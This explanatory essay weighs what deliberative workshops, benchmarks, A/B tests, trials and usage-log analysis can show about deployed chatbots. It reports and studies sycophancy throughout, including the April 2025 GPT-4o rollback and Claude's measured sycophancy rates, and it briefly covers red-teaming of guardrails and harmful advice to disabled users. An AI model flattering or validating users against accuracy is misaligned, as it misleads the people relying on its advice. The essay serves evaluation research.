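# What small deliberative workshops can and cannot reveal about deployed AI behavior

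## What a deliberative workshop is and what it is asked to show

A deliberative workshop is a facilitated meeting in which people, usually about 5 to 50, learn about a subject or try a product, discuss it and give reasoned judgments. The format grew out of the focus group as a more in-depth alternative, according to *Deliberative Workshop*, a guide by the British public participation charity Involve. Companies, universities and public bodies now hold these workshops on AI systems already in public use and publish conclusions about how the systems behave. Researchers disagree about what the conclusions are worth. Twenty people who spend a day with a chatbot may notice something that no test has picked up, but they see only a tiny part of what it does with its millions of users, and they see it after a briefing and with a facilitator present.

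### From recruitment to report

The organizers first decide whom to invite. Jeon, Bunyi and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Designing AI For Mental Health Support With Young Adults of Color (YOC)*, give a full account of a two-day workshop on ChatGPT. They recruited through earlier youth research programs, community organizations and word of mouth, and invited 13 of the 29 people who expressed interest. All 13 were people of color aged 18 to 24 who used a chatbot at least once a week. Organizers who want a closer match to the general population can draw names by lot within groups such as age bands, though Involve warns that this adds significant cost. O'Cathain (2025), in *Workshops as a qualitative research method in health research*, cites a review in which workshops had between 4 and 47 participants and lasted from one hour to more than a day. One facilitator can usually handle no more than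 8 to 12 people, so larger groups are split across tables.

In the briefing that follows, participants learn about the subject and perhaps hear experts who disagree. Its timing can matter. Jeon and colleagues held back a prepared list of problematic chatbot behaviors until the second day so that it would not frame what people noticed on the first.

Participants then use the system or review outputs prepared for them. In the ChatGPT workshop, they held two 15-minute conversations, alone or in pairs. For the first, the researchers asked them what another young person of color might ask a chatbot about mental health. In the second, participants explored when the chatbot would push back and how a user might get around that. Qadri, Díaz and colleagues (2025) used prepared outputs in *The Case for "Thick Evaluations" of Cultural Representation in AI*. They asked 37 people in Sri Lanka, Pakistan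 and India to write prompts for pictures of their own cultures. A researcher generated the images, and each participant commented on them privately before joining a four-hour group session.

The discussion that follows is the core of the event. Facilitators ask people to compare what they saw, give reasons and answer each other, while recorders and note-takers capture what they say. Researchers then usually do a thematic analysis, in which they attach short labels, called codes, to passages of the transcript and group the codes into themes. Often very few people do this. In *Young people's perceptions and recommendations for conversational generative artificial intelligence* (2026), which drew partly on four chatbot-testing workshops, two researchers each coded the same first transcript and compared notes. One then coded the rest, and the other independently coded one more transcript to bring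 in fresh ideas.

A sentence in the final report that begins "participants felt" has passed through a facilitator's questions and a researcher's coding. *Interactive AI and Human Behavior* (2025) presents its workshop findings as a "synthesized account" rather than a direct record of what the group agreed. Participants also received the manuscript so that they could point out misreadings.

O'Cathain separates workshops that produce knowledge for outsiders, which need ethics approval, written consent and formal analysis, from those that only advise a project team, for which a list of actions is enough. The first set of requirements applies to an organizer who publishes a claim about a chatbot in public use. Participants seldom control what happens after a workshop. Delgado, Madaio and colleagues (2023), in *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, reviewed 80 papers on participatory AI and found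 that most projects consulted people on particular design points but did not let them make the key decisions.

### Neighboring methods

An individual interview gives one person's account in depth, but nobody else is there to contradict it. Qadri and colleagues chose groups because they think people work out what counts as good cultural representation by talking to each other. One of their Sri Lankan participants said that five people looking at the same image would each point out something different.

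Deliberative workshops are harder to distinguish from focus groups. Involve's *The difference between participatory or deliberative process* classes focus groups as open-ended dialogue, which need not end in agreement, whereas in deliberation people weigh options and seek a shared conclusion. Workshops often fall between the two. For example, participants in the ChatGPT workshop could not agree on what role chatbots should have in formal mental health care, and that disagreement is one of the findings.

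In a red-teaming event, people try to make a system fail. In one pilot evaluation, the US standards agency NIST (2025) told red teamers to "break" a chatbot's guardrails and ordinary testers to keep chatting until they had the information they needed. Red-teaming events can be large. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) reports that 457 people enrolled in one US exercise. *Reality Check* (2025) points out that members of the public may find failures across cultures and languages that experts would not think to look for. But a failure forced by a determined tester does not show how often ordinary users would encounter it.

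A deliberative poll is bigger and more formal than a workshop. The political scientist James Fishkin developed the method. As *DeliberationBench* (2026) describes it, organizers poll a random, representative sample, give participants balanced briefing materials, arrange small-group discussions and questions to competing experts, and then poll them again. A November 2025 poll on AI agents involved 503 people in the United States and India, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*. Some polls add control groups, as the same lab did in *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, with 202 participants from across the United States and 52 from Colorado. The result is an estimate of what the public would think, after reflection, about how AI should behave. People can take part without examining any particular system's behavior.

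### Deployed behavior

Deployed behavior means what an AI system does with its actual users, in its released version and settings, over the whole range of use. This is difficult to observe because a chatbot's behavior varies with the version of the language model it runs on and with its system prompt, the standing instructions that the operator places before every conversation. For many chatbots, behavior also varies with stored information from each user's earlier conversations.

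Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, measured how memory and model version affect sycophancy, the tendency of a model to agree with, flatter or validate its user against accuracy or the user's own interest. They collected two weeks of real chatbot use from 38 American college students, then had five models answer requests for personal advice with and without that history. When Gemini 2.5 Pro had a memory profile of the user, its rate of overly agreeable answers rose by 45%. The rise was 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT-4.1 Mini, while GPT-5.1 showed no significant change. Newer models have since overtaken all of these, so the figures are dated, but they still show that the same kind of memory can affect two models from the same company differently.

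The system prompt also affects a model's behavior, but its effect can weaken during a conversation. *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) reports on three models that researchers had prompted to be cold or sarcastic. Over many turns, the cold versions all became warmer and the sarcastic ones became less hostile, though Gemini 2.5 Flash changed much less than the other two. One possible explanation is that as the conversation grows, the system prompt makes up a smaller share of the text the model is responding to, so its influence declines. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) takes this explanation from earlier work by Li and colleagues, who found significant drift within eight rounds of conversation.

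Conversation length matters for safety as well as tone. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) includes a study of real conversations in which ChatGPT's first reply violated no requirements but a later one did. In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), models talking with simulated users drifted furthest from their default character in philosophical conversations and in therapy-like ones about the user's emotional problems.

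Finally, behavior can differ from one user to the next. Chu, Wu and colleagues (2026) analyzed about 47,000 conversation turns with three chatbots in *When Chatbots Accommodate*. One of the chatbots, built on GPT-4.1, had 110 users who returned weekly for four weeks, and over that time it asked distressed users fewer and fewer follow-up questions. It also seemed to ask fewer questions of people with high scores for depression, anxiety and loneliness, though the researchers treat this comparison as exploratory.

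A workshop samples only a small part of how a deployed AI behaves. Jeon and colleagues gave their participants university accounts in temporary-chat mode, which was a reasonable way to protect privacy on a sensitive subject. But it also meant that participants used ChatGPT without the weeks of shared history that a regular user builds up.

### Four kinds of claim

People make at least four kinds of claim about a chatbot, and evidence that settles one of them may do nothing for another.

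An existence claim is a claim that the system can or does behave in a certain way at least once. In the ChatGPT workshop, an international student wrote about burnout and family expectations, and ChatGPT replied as if the student were an immigrant building a life in a new country. One chat log is enough to prove that ChatGPT can make this mistake.

A frequency claim states how often a behavior occurs in a given population of uses. Jain and colleagues cite an example from Cheng and colleagues, who used posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. In 42% of cases, models affirmed behavior that the forum's users had judged inappropriate. That rate applies to posts of this kind, and there is little reason to expect the same rate in conversations about cooking or code. NIST says in its guidance on generative AI that field tests with large groups of users can provide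 estimates of likelihood in real-world use. It lists focus groups and small user studies separately, as sources of feedback that organizations use more commonly in early development.

A normative claim is a judgment about whether a behavior is acceptable, and to whom. Two of Jeon's participants played a Hispanic student in conflict with a friend who supported anti-immigration policies, and ChatGPT advised that it was okay to stay quiet. One called the advice "off", and the other felt that silence was the wrong response when people need to stand up for their community. We could not determine whether they were right by counting how often ChatGPT gives this advice.

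A causal claim is a claim that the system, or a feature of it, affects users. The title of *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) is an example. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a careful causal claim should include the population, the type of AI access, the size of the change with its uncertainty, the comparison group and the period.

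Researchers can use several methods to gather evidence on a larger scale. A benchmark is a fixed set of prompts with a method for scoring the answers. In usage-log analysis, researchers classify past conversations; Chu and colleagues did something close to this, partly with transcripts that users had chosen to donate. In an A/B test, a company randomly gives different users different versions of its product and compares the results. A randomized controlled trial also assigns people at random, and it measures an effect on the people themselves, such as their performance or wellbeing. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalized chatbots over repeated sessions, shows why a comparison group is useful. Participants whose chatbot had a memory rated it as more competent as the sessions went on, but ratings also rose in the control group, so the increase by itself is not evidence that memory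 helped.

*Dimensions of Generative AI Evaluation Design* (Dow, Vaughan and colleagues, 2024) lists choices that any evaluator has to make, including the setting, the source of the inputs, the duration and the type of metric. A workshop takes place in a meeting room, gets its inputs from human participants and lasts a day or two. It often has no metric because it produces a set of themes, so its findings are hard to compare with a benchmark score.

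Each of these methods can be judged on two kinds of validity. Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures the concept it is named after. Chu and colleagues, for example, had to separate chatbot replies that validate a feeling from replies that agree with a belief. When two of them independently labeled 300 exchanges, their agreement was 0.66, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They attributed part of the disagreement to overlap between neighboring categories such as validating, caring and probing. External validity is the degree to which a finding holds for other people, tasks, settings, times and system versions. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends treating even a single randomized trial as evidence about one specific configuration, and there is little reason to generalize further from a workshop.

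### An invented workshop

Suppose an organization holds a one-day workshop on a general chatbot. Twenty-four people sit at four tables of six, with one facilitator per table, and each person has ten conversations with the chatbot, for 240 in all. The organizers write in their report that "the chatbot is too quick to agree with people in distress". Which of the four claims have they made?

At the very least, the claim is that on some occasion the chatbot agreed with someone who was distressed, or pretending to be, and that people at the table thought it should not have. The organizers can show this if they kept the logs.

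But "is too quick to" describes a habit, so the sentence also makes a claim about frequency, without specifying the number or the population. It could rest on nine conversations or ninety, and it could be about these 24 people or everyone who uses the chatbot when upset. The word "too" adds a normative claim, because it implies a right amount of agreement and somebody's view of what that amount is. Jain and colleagues similarly say that the point at which a model's mirroring of a user's viewpoint becomes excessive depends on a normative interpretation.

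The sentence contains no causal claim, though many readers will infer that the chatbot makes distressed people worse. The participants may have meant that, or they may equally have found the easy agreement dishonest or patronizing, whatever its effects. The word "agree" also raises a problem of construct validity, because it could cover both acknowledging someone's grief and endorsing their belief that all their friends hate them. Most people would want a chatbot to acknowledge grief but would be alarmed if it endorsed a belief like that.

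Researchers hold three main views about how to treat a sentence like this. The first is that workshops find problems that metrics miss, so the sentence is a valuable discovery even if nobody yet knows how common the behavior is. The second is that only measurement at scale shows how a system behaves, so the sentence remains a hypothesis until someone counts how often the behavior occurs. The third is that workshops should set the standard for acceptable behavior and other methods should measure against it, so the participants' main contribution is the judgment expressed by the word "too".

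## The view that workshops find problems which metrics miss

A metric measures only what its designers thought to measure. Supporters of this view argue that the people who design AI tests often lack the experience to think of everything that matters to users. *DisaBench* (Kim, Tanase and Mallon, 2026), a Microsoft study of how language models treat disability, mentions a blind user whom a model told to touch a hot pan to check whether an egg was done. A test for toxic language would pass this advice because it contains no insult, threat or crime, but many blind cooks would see the danger immediately.

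Supporters also value the discussion because people may sense that something is wrong with a reply before they can explain it, and others in the group can help them work out what it is. In the South Asian workshops on AI-generated images, Qadri and colleagues found that participants struggled to explain some of their objections and used phrases like "there's a vibe". A rating form with fixed categories would miss or misclassify that reaction, but in a workshop someone can ask what the participant means. If this goes well, the group identifies a new category of failure and explains whom it hurts, and researchers can then count how often it occurs.

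Few people would dispute that workshops can suggest what to measure. According to *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), Anthropic has called red teaming, a related method, a "qualitative approach" that can come before automated, quantitative evaluation. The more contentious claim is that workshops catch serious faults that existing metrics miss, and do so reliably enough that a company should act on their warnings even when its metrics look good.

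### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI faced that choice in the spring of 2025. On April 25 it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and three days later it began withdrawing the update because the new version was too sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on May 2, is the fullest source on how the update got through review.

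OpenAI checked each candidate model in several ways. Offline evaluations scored it on prepared prompts covering mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality. Safety evaluations dealt mostly with malicious users, but also with high-stakes questions on subjects such as suicide. In-house experts talked at length with the model, in what the company informally called "vibe checks", to catch problems that the automated tests might miss. OpenAI then gave the model to a small number of users in an A/B test and looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, their preferences in side-by-side comparisons and how they used the model.

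The April update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data, and an added training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main training signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that users' clicks can favor agreeable answers. This may also help explain why the A/B test gave no warning, since OpenAI was judging the model partly by users' approval, which it had partly trained the model to win.

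OpenAI's offline evaluations of GPT-4o generally looked good, though some expert testers said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. The company had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, but none of its launch evaluations tracked it. It decided to launch despite the testers' concerns because users in the A/B test had responded well.

The rollout ran from Thursday, April 24 to Friday, April 25. Users quickly complained that ChatGPT was praising everything they told it. When one user asked mockingly about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT said the idea had potential. By Sunday OpenAI accepted that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt late that night as a stopgap, and on Monday it started a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

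OpenAI said the launch was "the wrong call" and promised to treat issues such as deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to stop a release. It committed to blocking launches based on qualitative signals if necessary, even when A/B test results look good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests and, in some cases, let volunteers try a model before launch and give direct feedback.

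Some outside observers drew the same lesson. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a blog post named after OpenAI's, the software developer Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was trusting automated evaluations and A/B tests over the vibe checks. In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, the AI researcher Lambert (2025) was more sympathetic to the people who made the decision. Lambert estimated that they had hundreds of signals to check and noted that researchers build their careers on improving measurable scores. Slightly odd models are also common, and it can be very hard to tell what is wrong with one.

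The episode is good evidence that a few people who spend time with a model can notice a fault that did not show up in offline evaluations or a trial with real users. It is weaker evidence for workshops, because the testers were experienced model designers who knew OpenAI's written principles for model behavior thoroughly and whose judgment and taste the company trusted. OpenAI also does not describe any briefing or structured discussion among them. If the testers were right, that is a reason to have skilled people use a model before release, but it does not show whether 20 members of the public would have noticed anything.

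It is also unclear how much the testers understood. According to OpenAI, nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, and some testers were more worried about tone and style. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, cites employees who said that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had found the new version too eager to validate users and had set up an internal chat channel to discuss its sycophancy, apparently before the launch. If so, the testers had diagnosed the problem and their managers overruled them. In OpenAI's account, the testers had a vague unease that could have fitted many faults, and the diagnosis came later.

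Metrics can also detect sycophancy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Anthropic had developed an evaluation for it in 2022, three years before the update. OpenAI's metrics missed the problem because the company had not yet added such a test to its launch process. The testers were useful because they noticed a problem that OpenAI's tests did not cover, but a more complete set of tests might have detected it too.

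The human testers may also have missed a problem. OpenAI went back to a version from late March, but that version was one of "the last couple of" updates that its chief executive, Sam Altman, described as too sycophantic. Neither account mentions a warning from the testers about the March version, so either they didn't raise one or nobody has reported it publicly.

### What groups of participants have found

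Several group studies, most of them about culture and disability, have come closer to a workshop. *I wouldn't say offensive but* (Gadiraju, Kane and colleagues, 2023) reports on 19 online focus groups with 56 disabled people. Most groups had three members, so that everyone could lead a conversation with the chatbot and nobody would feel much pressure to agree with the others. The chatbot ran on Google's LaMDA, a model far weaker than today's, so the specific findings are out of date. A moderator began each conversation with a prepared request, such as a story about a person with disabilities doing their job, and the participants then asked their own questions.

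When the request named no particular disability, the chatbot mentioned wheelchairs most often. One group asked about invisible disabilities and got a story about a girl with no arms or legs. In another story, a little girl carried a wheelchair user across the street, and in a third, a man with no legs became a successful comedian and bought two new legs. Participants had seen these plots before and called some of them "inspiration porn", meaning stories that use disabled people to make other people feel good.

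Participants rarely described the answers as offensive or toxic. In a follow-up survey they suggested 33 other descriptions, including "dehumanizing" and "violation of autonomy". Gadiraju and colleagues drew on these to write six questions for people who label AI outputs, including how far a statement violates a person's autonomy and how much it assumes.

An automatic toxicity metric would probably have missed all this, but nobody ran one. The survey asked participants to rate replies for toxicity, hatefulness and stereotyping. Those ratings might have allowed a rough comparison, but the researchers used them only to prompt reflection and left them out of the analysis. They stated that they had mapped possible harms without systematically evaluating the model, and they left the question of how often the patterns occur to later studies.

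Qadri and colleagues show more clearly what discussion can add. Their participants judged images of their own cultures on five dimensions. The simplest was incorrectness, such as a misshapen Lotus Tower, the tallest structure in Sri Lanka. Another was missingness, as when one participant pointed out that none of the images showed a beach, although Sri Lanka is an island. Specificity concerned whether details such as a sari belonged to the right region. Images lacked coherence when they showed scenes that no local person would expect, such as people boating at a gurdwara, a Sikh place of worship. The last dimension was connotation, as when many images repeated a Western stereotype by giving Pakistani men beards.

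The Pakistani group argued about whether pictures of women in traditional dress were also a stereotype. One participant thought the images should represent the culture and not a small minority of women. Another replied that one picture in four could show a woman from a modern society. They disagreed about what such pictures are for, and a researcher who had only their separate scores could easily have mistaken that disagreement for noise.

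Here again, nobody ran a metric on the same images. Qadri and colleagues hypothesize that automatic measures may work well for incorrectness and badly for connotation, and they say future work should validate this. Their design came close to testing the effect of discussion, because participants commented on the images privately before they met. But the researchers describe how views shifted or held firm in conversation without counting how many judgments changed.

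Both studies used systems that the researchers had set up for the purpose. In *It Doesn't Know Anything About my Work*, Watkins, Moss and colleagues instead studied an AI assistant already in use in a factory, and drew on its users' knowledge of the job to evaluate it. They conclude that evaluations of this kind capture real-world functionality more accurately. Their abstract gives no conventional benchmark result for comparison, so it is hard to say how much more accurately, or what a benchmark had missed.

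### Hits, misses and false alarms

These studies can show that a problem exists without using a metric. In one focus group, LaMDA wrote that a character called Tom could not play basketball because he was in a wheelchair. Participants answered that wheelchair basketball is a well-established sport. Good benchmark scores would not change this finding, because the log records what LaMDA wrote.

It is fairly easy to show that a chatbot can fail in a particular way, because its answers vary from one attempt to the next and people who try for long enough can get many kinds of bad answer out of it. A discovery is worth more if the failure was previously unknown and matters to users, but the log alone is not enough to establish either.

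A bigger difficulty is that people publish the cases in which testers' unease proved justified. When testers feel uneasy and the launch then goes badly, the company may write a public review and journalists may interview its staff. There is no such coverage when testers feel uneasy and the launch goes well, or when automated tests catch faults while the testers are happy. Workshop reports probably have a similar bias, since if a group raises ten concerns and only one proves justified, people are likely to remember that one.

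Lambert quotes the Amazon founder Jeff Bezos as saying that when data and anecdotes disagree, "the anecdotes are usually right". This is a claim about frequency, and nobody has published the frequencies for AI testers. As a hypothetical example, suppose a company tests 100 updates, 5 of which have a serious behavioral fault, and its testers feel uneasy about 4 of those 5. If they also feel uneasy about 30 of the 95 sound updates, about 12% of their 34 warnings are right. If they feel uneasy about only 5 of the sound updates, 44% of their 9 warnings are right. The GPT-4o episode is consistent with either rate of false warnings.

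Even the first team might be worth listening to. Before an update reaches hundreds of millions of people, a 12% chance of a serious fault could justify a week's delay to test whatever the testers disliked, though it would be a poor reason to abandon the update. OpenAI's promise to block launches on qualitative signals could therefore be a small burden or a very large one, depending on a false-alarm rate that the company has not published. By May 2025 it had released five major updates to GPT-4o, and if it kept notes from the vibe checks, it could at least report what testers thought of each one.

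A false alarm is harder to define for a workshop. A group may misunderstand what the system did, which is clearly an error. It may also report something real but extremely rare, or object to something that others in the same community accept. The Pakistani participants who disagreed about traditional dress could each have considered the other's complaint a false alarm. Someone has to decide whose judgment sets the standard before anyone can count false alarms, and supporters of the third view start from that problem.

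### What a fair comparison would need

To find out whether workshops catch what metrics miss, researchers would have to run both on the same version of a system, with the same system prompt and memory settings. They would choose the metrics in advance and record every concern the group raised, including those that led nowhere. They would also need an independent way to decide which problems were real, such as a separate panel that didn't know whether a person or a program had raised each one. They could then count the problems that both methods found, those that only the workshop found, those that only the metrics found, and those that neither found but users later reported.

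The effort on each side would also have to be comparable, which is hard to arrange. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), a study of attacks on AI defenses, discusses the same difficulty in red teaming. Human attackers range from experts to beginners, so averaging their results can make people look less capable than they are. Automated methods often make orders of magnitude more attempts, while people write more slowly but not necessarily less effectively. A researcher could equalize attempts, hours or money, and which side wins might depend on that choice.

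Researchers could avoid having to decide which reported problems are real by planting one themselves. They could give some groups an ordinary chatbot and others a version made deliberately more sycophantic, without telling anyone which was which. They could then count how many groups with the altered version noticed the change and how many with the ordinary one complained of sycophancy. If other participants tested the same versions alone, the comparison would also show whether discussion helped.

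No published study appears to have done this with a deliberative workshop. Kim and colleagues come closest to the simpler comparison on the same outputs. They held five one-hour online workshops with more than 100 disabled people, and also had red teamers and disabled contributors probe several models directly. They used the results to list twelve kinds of harm, from physically dangerous advice to pity. Disabled contributors could veto any category they did not recognize as meaningful. The workshops also supplied ideas for prompts. For example, participants had noticed that a model might reason in a discriminatory way if the user wrote as an employer.

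The team then wrote 175 prompts and collected answers from three models, 525 in all. Two annotators from a group of four with experience of disability labeled each answer as harmful or safe, and a fifth person settled disagreements. In the final labels, 23.6% of the answers were harmful. The researchers also ran two automatic classifiers on the same answers, OpenAI's moderation tool and a hate-speech detector. The classifiers flagged 1% and 2% of the harmful answers, and none outside the category of stereotyping.

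The measured gap is very large, but it is better evidence about those two classifiers than about metrics in general. Their developers built them to find hate speech and other overtly unacceptable content, whereas much of the harm in this study was bad advice or condescension. A stronger competitor would be a model judge, an AI model that applies written criteria to another model's answers, using the twelve categories as its criteria. Kim and colleagues chose not to release an automated judge because they think automated pipelines lack human evaluation.

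The human labels were not very stable. The first two annotators disagreed on 27% of the answers. Their average agreement beyond chance was 0.31 out of 1, and only 0.09 for pity. Kim and colleagues attribute this to real disagreement among disabled people about what counts as harm, which is plausible, particularly since agreement was much higher on physical danger. Still, the comparison treats the final labels as the truth, so it cannot reveal harms overlooked by the annotators, who included all three researchers.

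Readers also cannot tell which of the twelve categories would have been missing without the workshops. Participants identified patterns that the red teaming had already found, and added others, but the researchers kept no data on individual contributions.

The people who did the labeling also worked separately. So did the participants in an earlier study, *Cold, Calculated, and Condescending* (Phutane, Seelam and Vashistha, 2024), which used surveys to compare how 130 disabled people and several AI models judged 200 online comments. Kim and colleagues summarize its result as showing that the models systematically underestimate harm. Both studies support the idea that people with relevant experience notice things that automatic judges miss, but neither tested whether those people notice more when they talk together.

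## The view that only measurement at scale shows how a system behaves

A popular chatbot has far more conversations than anyone could read, and across them it does many different things, each at some rate. Supporters of this view argue that nobody can learn those rates from a few memorable cases. If someone tells them that a chatbot "is too quick to agree with people in distress", they will ask how that person chose the conversations, how much chance could have affected the result, and whether another team using the same method would get the same answer.

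This objection holds against the invented workshop with 24 participants. Suppose the chatbot agreed too easily in 90 of its 240 conversations, or 38%. Those conversations depended on what two dozen people chose to type on one day, after a briefing, and they don't represent any larger population.

*Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) sets a similar standard, calling for instruments that give consistent results that generalize. It considers red-teaming exercises and case-by-case audits well short of that standard, and static benchmarks poorly suited to showing how deployed systems perform. So a person can insist on measurement at scale without trusting every score a company publishes.

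### Benchmarks, A/B tests and randomized trials

A benchmark shows how often a model behaves a certain way on the benchmark's own prompts. Because the prompts and scoring method are fixed, other people can repeat the test and compare two versions of a model under the same conditions. How well the results apply to real use depends on how closely the prompts resemble what users type.

An A/B test runs on real users, and random assignment lets the company attribute a difference in outcomes to the change it made. But the company learns only about the outcomes it measures, and OpenAI's test of the GPT-4o update did not measure sycophancy.

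Researchers would need a randomized trial to show that a chatbot's easy agreement makes distressed people worse off. They could assign some people to a more agreeable chatbot and others to a less agreeable one, then measure their wellbeing. Comparing people who already use a chatbot with people who don't would not be enough. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* notes that early adopters tend to already be more skilled or motivated.

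Randomization can also fail in practice. People in the control group may start using a chatbot on their own, or pick up its advice from colleagues who have access. The company may update the model halfway through the trial. The guidelines therefore tell researchers to fix the model version, monitor who actually uses the system and, where participants influence each other, randomize whole teams or classes instead of individuals. They also require a p-value below 0.005 for new causal claims, instead of the usual 0.05. (A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if there were no real effect.) According to the guidelines, a trial with 30 people in each group has less than a 20% chance of detecting a moderate effect at that threshold.

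Even a flawless trial can measure the wrong thing and produce what the guidelines call "a credible answer to the wrong question". For example, if the researchers recorded how satisfied people felt right after the conversation, they might conclude that agreeable chatbots do people good.

### Counting behavior in usage logs

Usage logs are the most direct evidence of deployed behavior because they record it. They are also private, so Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, studies them with a tool called Anthropic Insights (formerly Clio) that lets researchers see patterns without reading anyone's conversations.

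Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) explains how the tool works. Researchers write a fixed list of questions, such as whether the assistant ever pushes back on the user. Claude reads each conversation in the sample and answers every question. The tool counts the answers to questions that have set options. For open-ended questions, it turns each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the K-means algorithm groups answers whose numbers are similar. Claude then writes a description of each group. The tool drops any group with too few conversations or accounts, and the researchers receive only the descriptions and the counts.

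Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) used this approach to study sycophancy. It started with a random sample of 1 million conversations from March and April 2026, or about 639,000 after filtering for unique users. A classifier identified 37,657 in which someone wanted to know what to do in their own life. An automatic grader then checked whether Claude was willing to push back, kept to its position when challenged, praised ideas only as much as they deserved and spoke frankly. By this measure, Claude was sycophantic in 9% of these conversations overall, 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality.

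In a sample of this size, the margin of error on the 9% is only about 0.3 percentage points either way. The counts also helped Anthropic decide what to fix first. Spirituality had the highest rate of sycophancy, but people asked about relationships so much more often that those conversations contained the most sycophancy in total, so the company concentrated its training there. The team also found that Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations where the user pushed back, compared with 9% of those where the user did not. A workshop of twenty-four people might have noticed any of these patterns, but it could not have ranked them by how often they occur.

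Anthropic has used larger samples to study less common problems. In a study of what it calls disempowerment, it examined about 1.5 million interactions from one week in December 2025 and saw no meaningful potential for disempowerment in the vast majority. It also looked for signs such as users depending on Claude for day-to-day tasks.

The margin of error covers only chance, though, not mistakes by the grader, which was itself a Claude model. Staff checked a small subset of its decisions by hand, using conversations that users had agreed to share. If the grader wrongly flagged 3 out of every 100 sound conversations, nearly a third of the sycophancy it reported would be false alarms, and a sample ten times as large would not reduce that share.

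Anthropic acknowledges the tool's limits in its own guidance. The accuracy figures it has published come from questions about a conversation's topic, and the original paper did not validate judgments of how the model behaved. If a question asks Claude to name a problem and doesn't allow the answer "nothing notable", Claude will find a problem in every conversation. Claude also tends to assume the worst in its descriptions, so it may describe ordinary agreement as "uncritical sycophancy". A second run on the same data will produce different groups, so Anthropic advises researchers to measure how common something is with fixed categories and to use the open-ended groups only for insight into what each category contains.

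Outside researchers have even less opportunity to catch mistakes. In 2026 Anthropic let three groups design their own studies of its logs. One of them, a team at Stanford University, analyzed 249,834 conversations to learn what people use Claude for and who is in charge of the work (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026, *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*). To test each of their questions, they labeled ten conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs, and compared their labels with a model's. The model's labels matched theirs 56% of the time. They reworded the model's instructions until its labels matched every time on the same conversations.

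That is a weak test, because even a perfect score on ten fresh conversations would be compatible with an error rate of about one in four. WildChat also contains more casual and creative use than Claude's logs do, and Anthropic (2026) reports that some of the outside groups' questions worked well on WildChat but produced misleading categories on real Claude conversations. Such errors were hard to catch because nobody could read those conversations. The Stanford team's percentages were very precise because they came from a quarter of a million conversations, but the labels could still have been wrong.

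The three studies also covered only people on consumer plans, so they provide no data on business customers or on products that other companies build on Claude. Anthropic decides who gets access to the logs, whereas a workshop organizer needs no such permission. Anthropic believes these were the first public, independent studies of an AI company's own usage data.

### Interviews with 80,000 people

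Logs don't show what people did with an answer or what they thought of it. Interviews can, but a human interviewer can do only a few a day. Anthropic has tried to remove this limit with Anthropic Interviewer, a version of Claude that drafts an interview plan for human researchers to edit, interviews each person in writing, and helps the researchers analyze the transcripts.

In its first test, Anthropic (2025) interviewed 1,250 professionals for 10 to 15 minutes each. A thousand came from the general workforce, 125 were scientists and 125 had creative jobs. It then invited people with Claude accounts to take part over one week in December 2025, and 80,508 did, from 159 countries and in 70 languages. Anthropic published the results in March 2026 in *What 81,000 people want from AI*.

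Neither group is a random sample. Anthropic found the professionals through crowdworking platforms, where people do small online tasks for pay, and it warns that they may be more positive about AI or more experienced with it than other workers. The participants in the larger study were active Claude users who chose to respond. Nearly half lived in North America or Western Europe, and only about 2,000 lived in Sub-Saharan Africa. The interviewer also asked everyone about their hopes before their concerns. Anthropic rated 67% of participants as positive about AI. That figure is not a reliable measure of opinion across the world or even among Claude's users, although the large number of participants makes its margin of error tiny.

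In the larger study, 29% of participants said they had already seen AI's unreliability get in the way of good decisions. This is a share of people, so it does not measure how often AI gives unreliable answers. Someone who uses a chatbot every day for a year and remembers two bad mistakes would be included in the 29%. The participants were also talking about AI in general, including other companies' products.

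The first study made it possible to compare people's accounts of their AI use with the logs. Among the professionals, 65% described AI's main role in their work as augmentative, meaning they worked on tasks together with it, and 35% as automative, meaning it did tasks for them. When Anthropic classified Claude conversations, it found 47% augmentation and 49% automation, with the rest unclassified.

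Anthropic lists several possible reasons why the interviews and the logs differ. People may overestimate how much of the work they do. The interviewees were not the people in the logs, and they might have used different chatbots for different tasks. People may also rework an answer after the chat ends, in which case their use would look more automatic in the log than it was.

In the Stanford study, Shao and colleagues sorted conversations by how much control the user kept. The human led and the AI assisted in 72% of them, and the AI did all or most of the work in only 18%. By that measure, the logs are much closer to what the professionals said. The two log studies cover different periods and define their categories differently, so neither refutes the other. But if results from the same chatbot's logs can differ this much, the gap between interviews and logs may have more to do with definitions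 than with self-deception. A better test would be to interview people and then, with their permission, classify their conversations.

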